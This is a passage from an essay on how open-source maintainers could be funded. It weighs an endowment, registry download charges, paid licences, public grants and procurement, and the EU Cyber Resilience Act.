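A careful fund would count only projects that somebody uses. Many of these are private and don't appear in registries. AI platforms have an advantage because their agents work inside companies' private code and could record its indirect dependencies too. They would still miss the compression library unless they traced code that one package has copied from another. Some companies would also refuse to let an AI supplier report what their products contain, even though the economists think such counts reveal little.

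### The Open Source Endowment

An endowment invests its donations and spends only part of the return, so its grants can continue without new donations. According to *Our Mission*, the Open Source Endowment, a US charity founded in 2025, aims to pay out 5% of its fund each year. By late November 2026 it had $777,000 from 117 donors. At that rate it can give away about $39,000 a year, enough for seven of its planned grants of roughly $5,000.

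The fund's target is $100 million, according to *Silicon Valley's open wallet for open source*. That would provide $5 million a year, enough for 1,000 small grants or 33 maintainers at $150,000 each. Paying even one maintainer at that rate requires $3 million in the fund.

The endowment is far from that. It launched in early 2026 with roughly $700,000 from more than 60 founding donors, including the founders of curl and Nginx, according to Open Source For You's *World's First OSS Endowment Backs Maintainers With Investment Income*. The fund has since grown by only about 11%, and some of that is presumably investment income. Whitacre, in *Welcoming the Open Source Endowment*, compares its members to university alumni donors and mentions Harvard's $57 billion endowment, which took centuries to build. The Open Source Endowment may do better with gifts of shares in young technology companies,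 which it can hold until the companies are sold or go public.

The endowment aims to earn 6% to 8% a year from a low-risk portfolio, which seems optimistic. Even if it does, paying out 5% would leave only 1% to 3% for costs and inflation, so its grants could slowly lose value.

The Open Source Endowment's grant formula suits neglected components better than most sponsorship does. It combines a value score, based on measures such as downloads and dependent projects, with a risk score based on active maintainers, past vulnerabilities and existing funding. The endowment excludes projects with company backing. Maintainers could raise their project's risk score by neglecting security, but hardly any would do that for a $5,000 grant.

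Companies may donate to the endowment but get no governing rights. Individuals who give at least $1,000 a year become members, who are meant to elect up to five directors in future. The founder, the venture capitalist Konstantin Vinogradov, has a board seat for 15 years. These rules keep corporate sponsors from controlling the endowment, but they give one investor a lot of lasting influence.

Spent directly, the endowment's $777,000 could pay five maintainers for a year. At its current size, the endowment would take about 20 years to pay out the same amount, but its grants can continue indefinitely and no sponsor can cancel them. This makes it a reasonable way to support an old library that needs a few weeks of attention every year, but a poor way to deal with a sudden surge of vulnerability reports.

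### Charging heavy users of registries

Registries might collect money from companies more easily than maintainers can. In September 2025 the operators of PyPI, Maven Central and several other registries issued a joint statement, reprinted in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). According to IT Brew's *Stewards of public open source infrastructure say it's time to change* (2025), they said a few companies and non-profits paid for services that handle billions of downloads a month, while most large users did not contribute sustainably. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* proposes charging commercial users and keeping access free for individuals.

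A registry may need to bill only a few users. Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of use at Maven Central, which Sonatype runs. One address can serve a whole company, so use is less concentrated among individual programmers, but companies are the intended customers.

Registries handled nearly 10 trillion downloads in 2025, according to the Rust Foundation. At an invented price of $1 per 100,000 downloads, they would raise about $83 million a year if 83% of downloads came from paying customers.

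They would collect much less in practice, because companies would start storing packages on their own servers. That would still help the registries. LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* quotes their complaint about "often wasteful automated usage", which AI has increased. A charge is therefore a good way to reduce server costs and pay for the remainder, but a poor way to fund maintainers, because it raises less money as it prevents more waste.

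Sharing any surplus with maintainers according to downloads would also reward fake downloads, as in the date converter example. At $1 per 100,000 downloads, the converter's owner would pay $600 for 60 million fake ones and gain $150,000 from the pool in that example.

Charging for downloads would create some paperwork. Registries would have to know who was downloading, so companies would need accounts, and an unpaid invoice could stop a company from building its software. A large free allowance would spare small firms most of this, but large firms might split their downloads across many accounts to stay under the limit, so registries would have to watch for that.

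### Licences that require payment

A paid licence legally requires companies to pay for using the software, but the software is then no longer open source.

Akka, a toolkit for building programs that run across many computers, shows the difficulty of charging large users. In 2022 its developer, Lightbend, began requiring companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue to pay to use new versions in their live systems. Outside developers took the last open-source version and continued it as Pekko at the Apache Software Foundation. Large users could pay Lightbend, move to Pekko, or stay on the old version of Akka while it still received fixes.

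A company may leave even when the fee is small because it doesn't want to set a precedent. An average application has more than 500 open-source components, according to the Open Source Endowment. If a company paid $2,000 a year for one of them and the maintainers of the other 499 then asked for the same, it would owe $1 million a year and have 500 agreements to track. Services like Tidelift and thanks.dev already let a company pay for all its components with a single bill, but those payments are voluntary.

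Packages that are installed only as dependencies of other packages have even less bargaining power. In 2021 the maintainers of `requests`, one of Python's most popular packages, replaced chardet with a permissively licensed alternative because chardet, though free, had a copyleft licence that raised legal doubts for projects that bundle `requests`. A demand for payment would give other projects a much stronger reason to remove a dependency, because their own users would have to pay too.

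Paid licences can still work for a component that is more like a product, such as tldraw, which has one developer, visible features and customers who would find it hard to switch. But AI makes it cheaper to move to a fork or write a replacement, so a licence fee probably has to stay well below the cost of having an agent do either.

### Grants and government contracts

Governments can tax companies that would never donate. But countries can also free ride on each other's spending. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, paid for a PHP audit that helped websites everywhere. A large country may still benefit enough to pay, just as a very large company may.

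Developers already want far more public money than is available. NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation, chose 60 of 599 proposals in one round of its NGI Zero Commons Fund, which has now supported 494 projects. Not all of the rejected proposals were worth funding. The winners included independent mobile operating systems and applications for the general public, and this kind of competition probably favours interesting new software over routine upkeep.

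Governments also spend heavily on software built from open components. Germany has budgeted €108 million over four years for a new version of its federal website system, which is written in PHP, according to Bergmann. Of this, €73.2 million is for moving and relaunching websites, €26.88 million for developing and supporting the product, and €8 million for running it. More than 80 federal bodies use the system for well over 250 websites. Bergmann doesn't use these figures to argue that PHP deserves more money. But if Germany set aside 1% of the budget for shared components, that would come to €270,000 a year, more than a third of what the PHP Foundation received from all its donors in 2025.

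Procurement could direct more of this spending to maintainers. In *Funding the Commons, Rewarding Contributors*, Foucard argued at a Brussels summit in November 2026 that public buyers should use procurement to reward contributions to the projects they rely on. She represents the association behind TYPO3, on which Germany's system is built, so her members could benefit. Governments could give bidders extra points for employing maintainers. If they counted accepted changes instead, bidders could have AI agents submit hundreds of trivial ones, which maintainers would have to review.

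### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the products with digital parts that they sell, from security cameras to accounting programs. This responsibility covers components they got for free, but the act doesn't require them to pay the maintainers.

Suppose a camera maker uses OpenSSL. Before selling the camera in the EU, it must check with due care that OpenSSL doesn't make the product insecure, and keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies. It must then handle vulnerabilities for the camera's expected lifetime, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in OpenSSL, it must tell OpenSSL's maintainers and share the code for any fix it writes. It must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The most serious violations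 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the original law's timetable, the Act's reporting duties started to apply in September 2026, and most of the others apply from December 2027.

Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties. The Act calls them open-source software stewards. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development. They can't be fined for breaking these rules. The Act places no duties on people who only contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for, or on volunteers who publish software without trying to make money from it.

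This removes part of the benefit of free riding for manufacturers. A camera maker that has never paid for OpenSSL must still make sure that somebody fixes it, and hiring one of its maintainers may be the easiest way. But the company can also comply by writing its own patch, switching to another library or removing the feature, so the law does not guarantee that maintainers get paid.

The law could also increase maintainers' work. A thousand manufacturers might report the same flaw or send a volunteer long security questionnaires. The volunteer doesn't have to answer, but someone still has to read the messages. Small manufacturers may also lack the staff to do the checks themselves. The Act partly addresses these problems by allowing the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes for certifying the security of open-source software. A foundation could then charge manufacturers for one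 shared assessment, replacing a thousand separate ones, and use some of the money for repairs.

The Act doesn't apply to most organisations that only run open-source software. The dental clinic's booking site would probably fall outside it, because the clinic sells dentistry and the site isn't part of a digital product. Most websites that run on PHP are probably outside it too.
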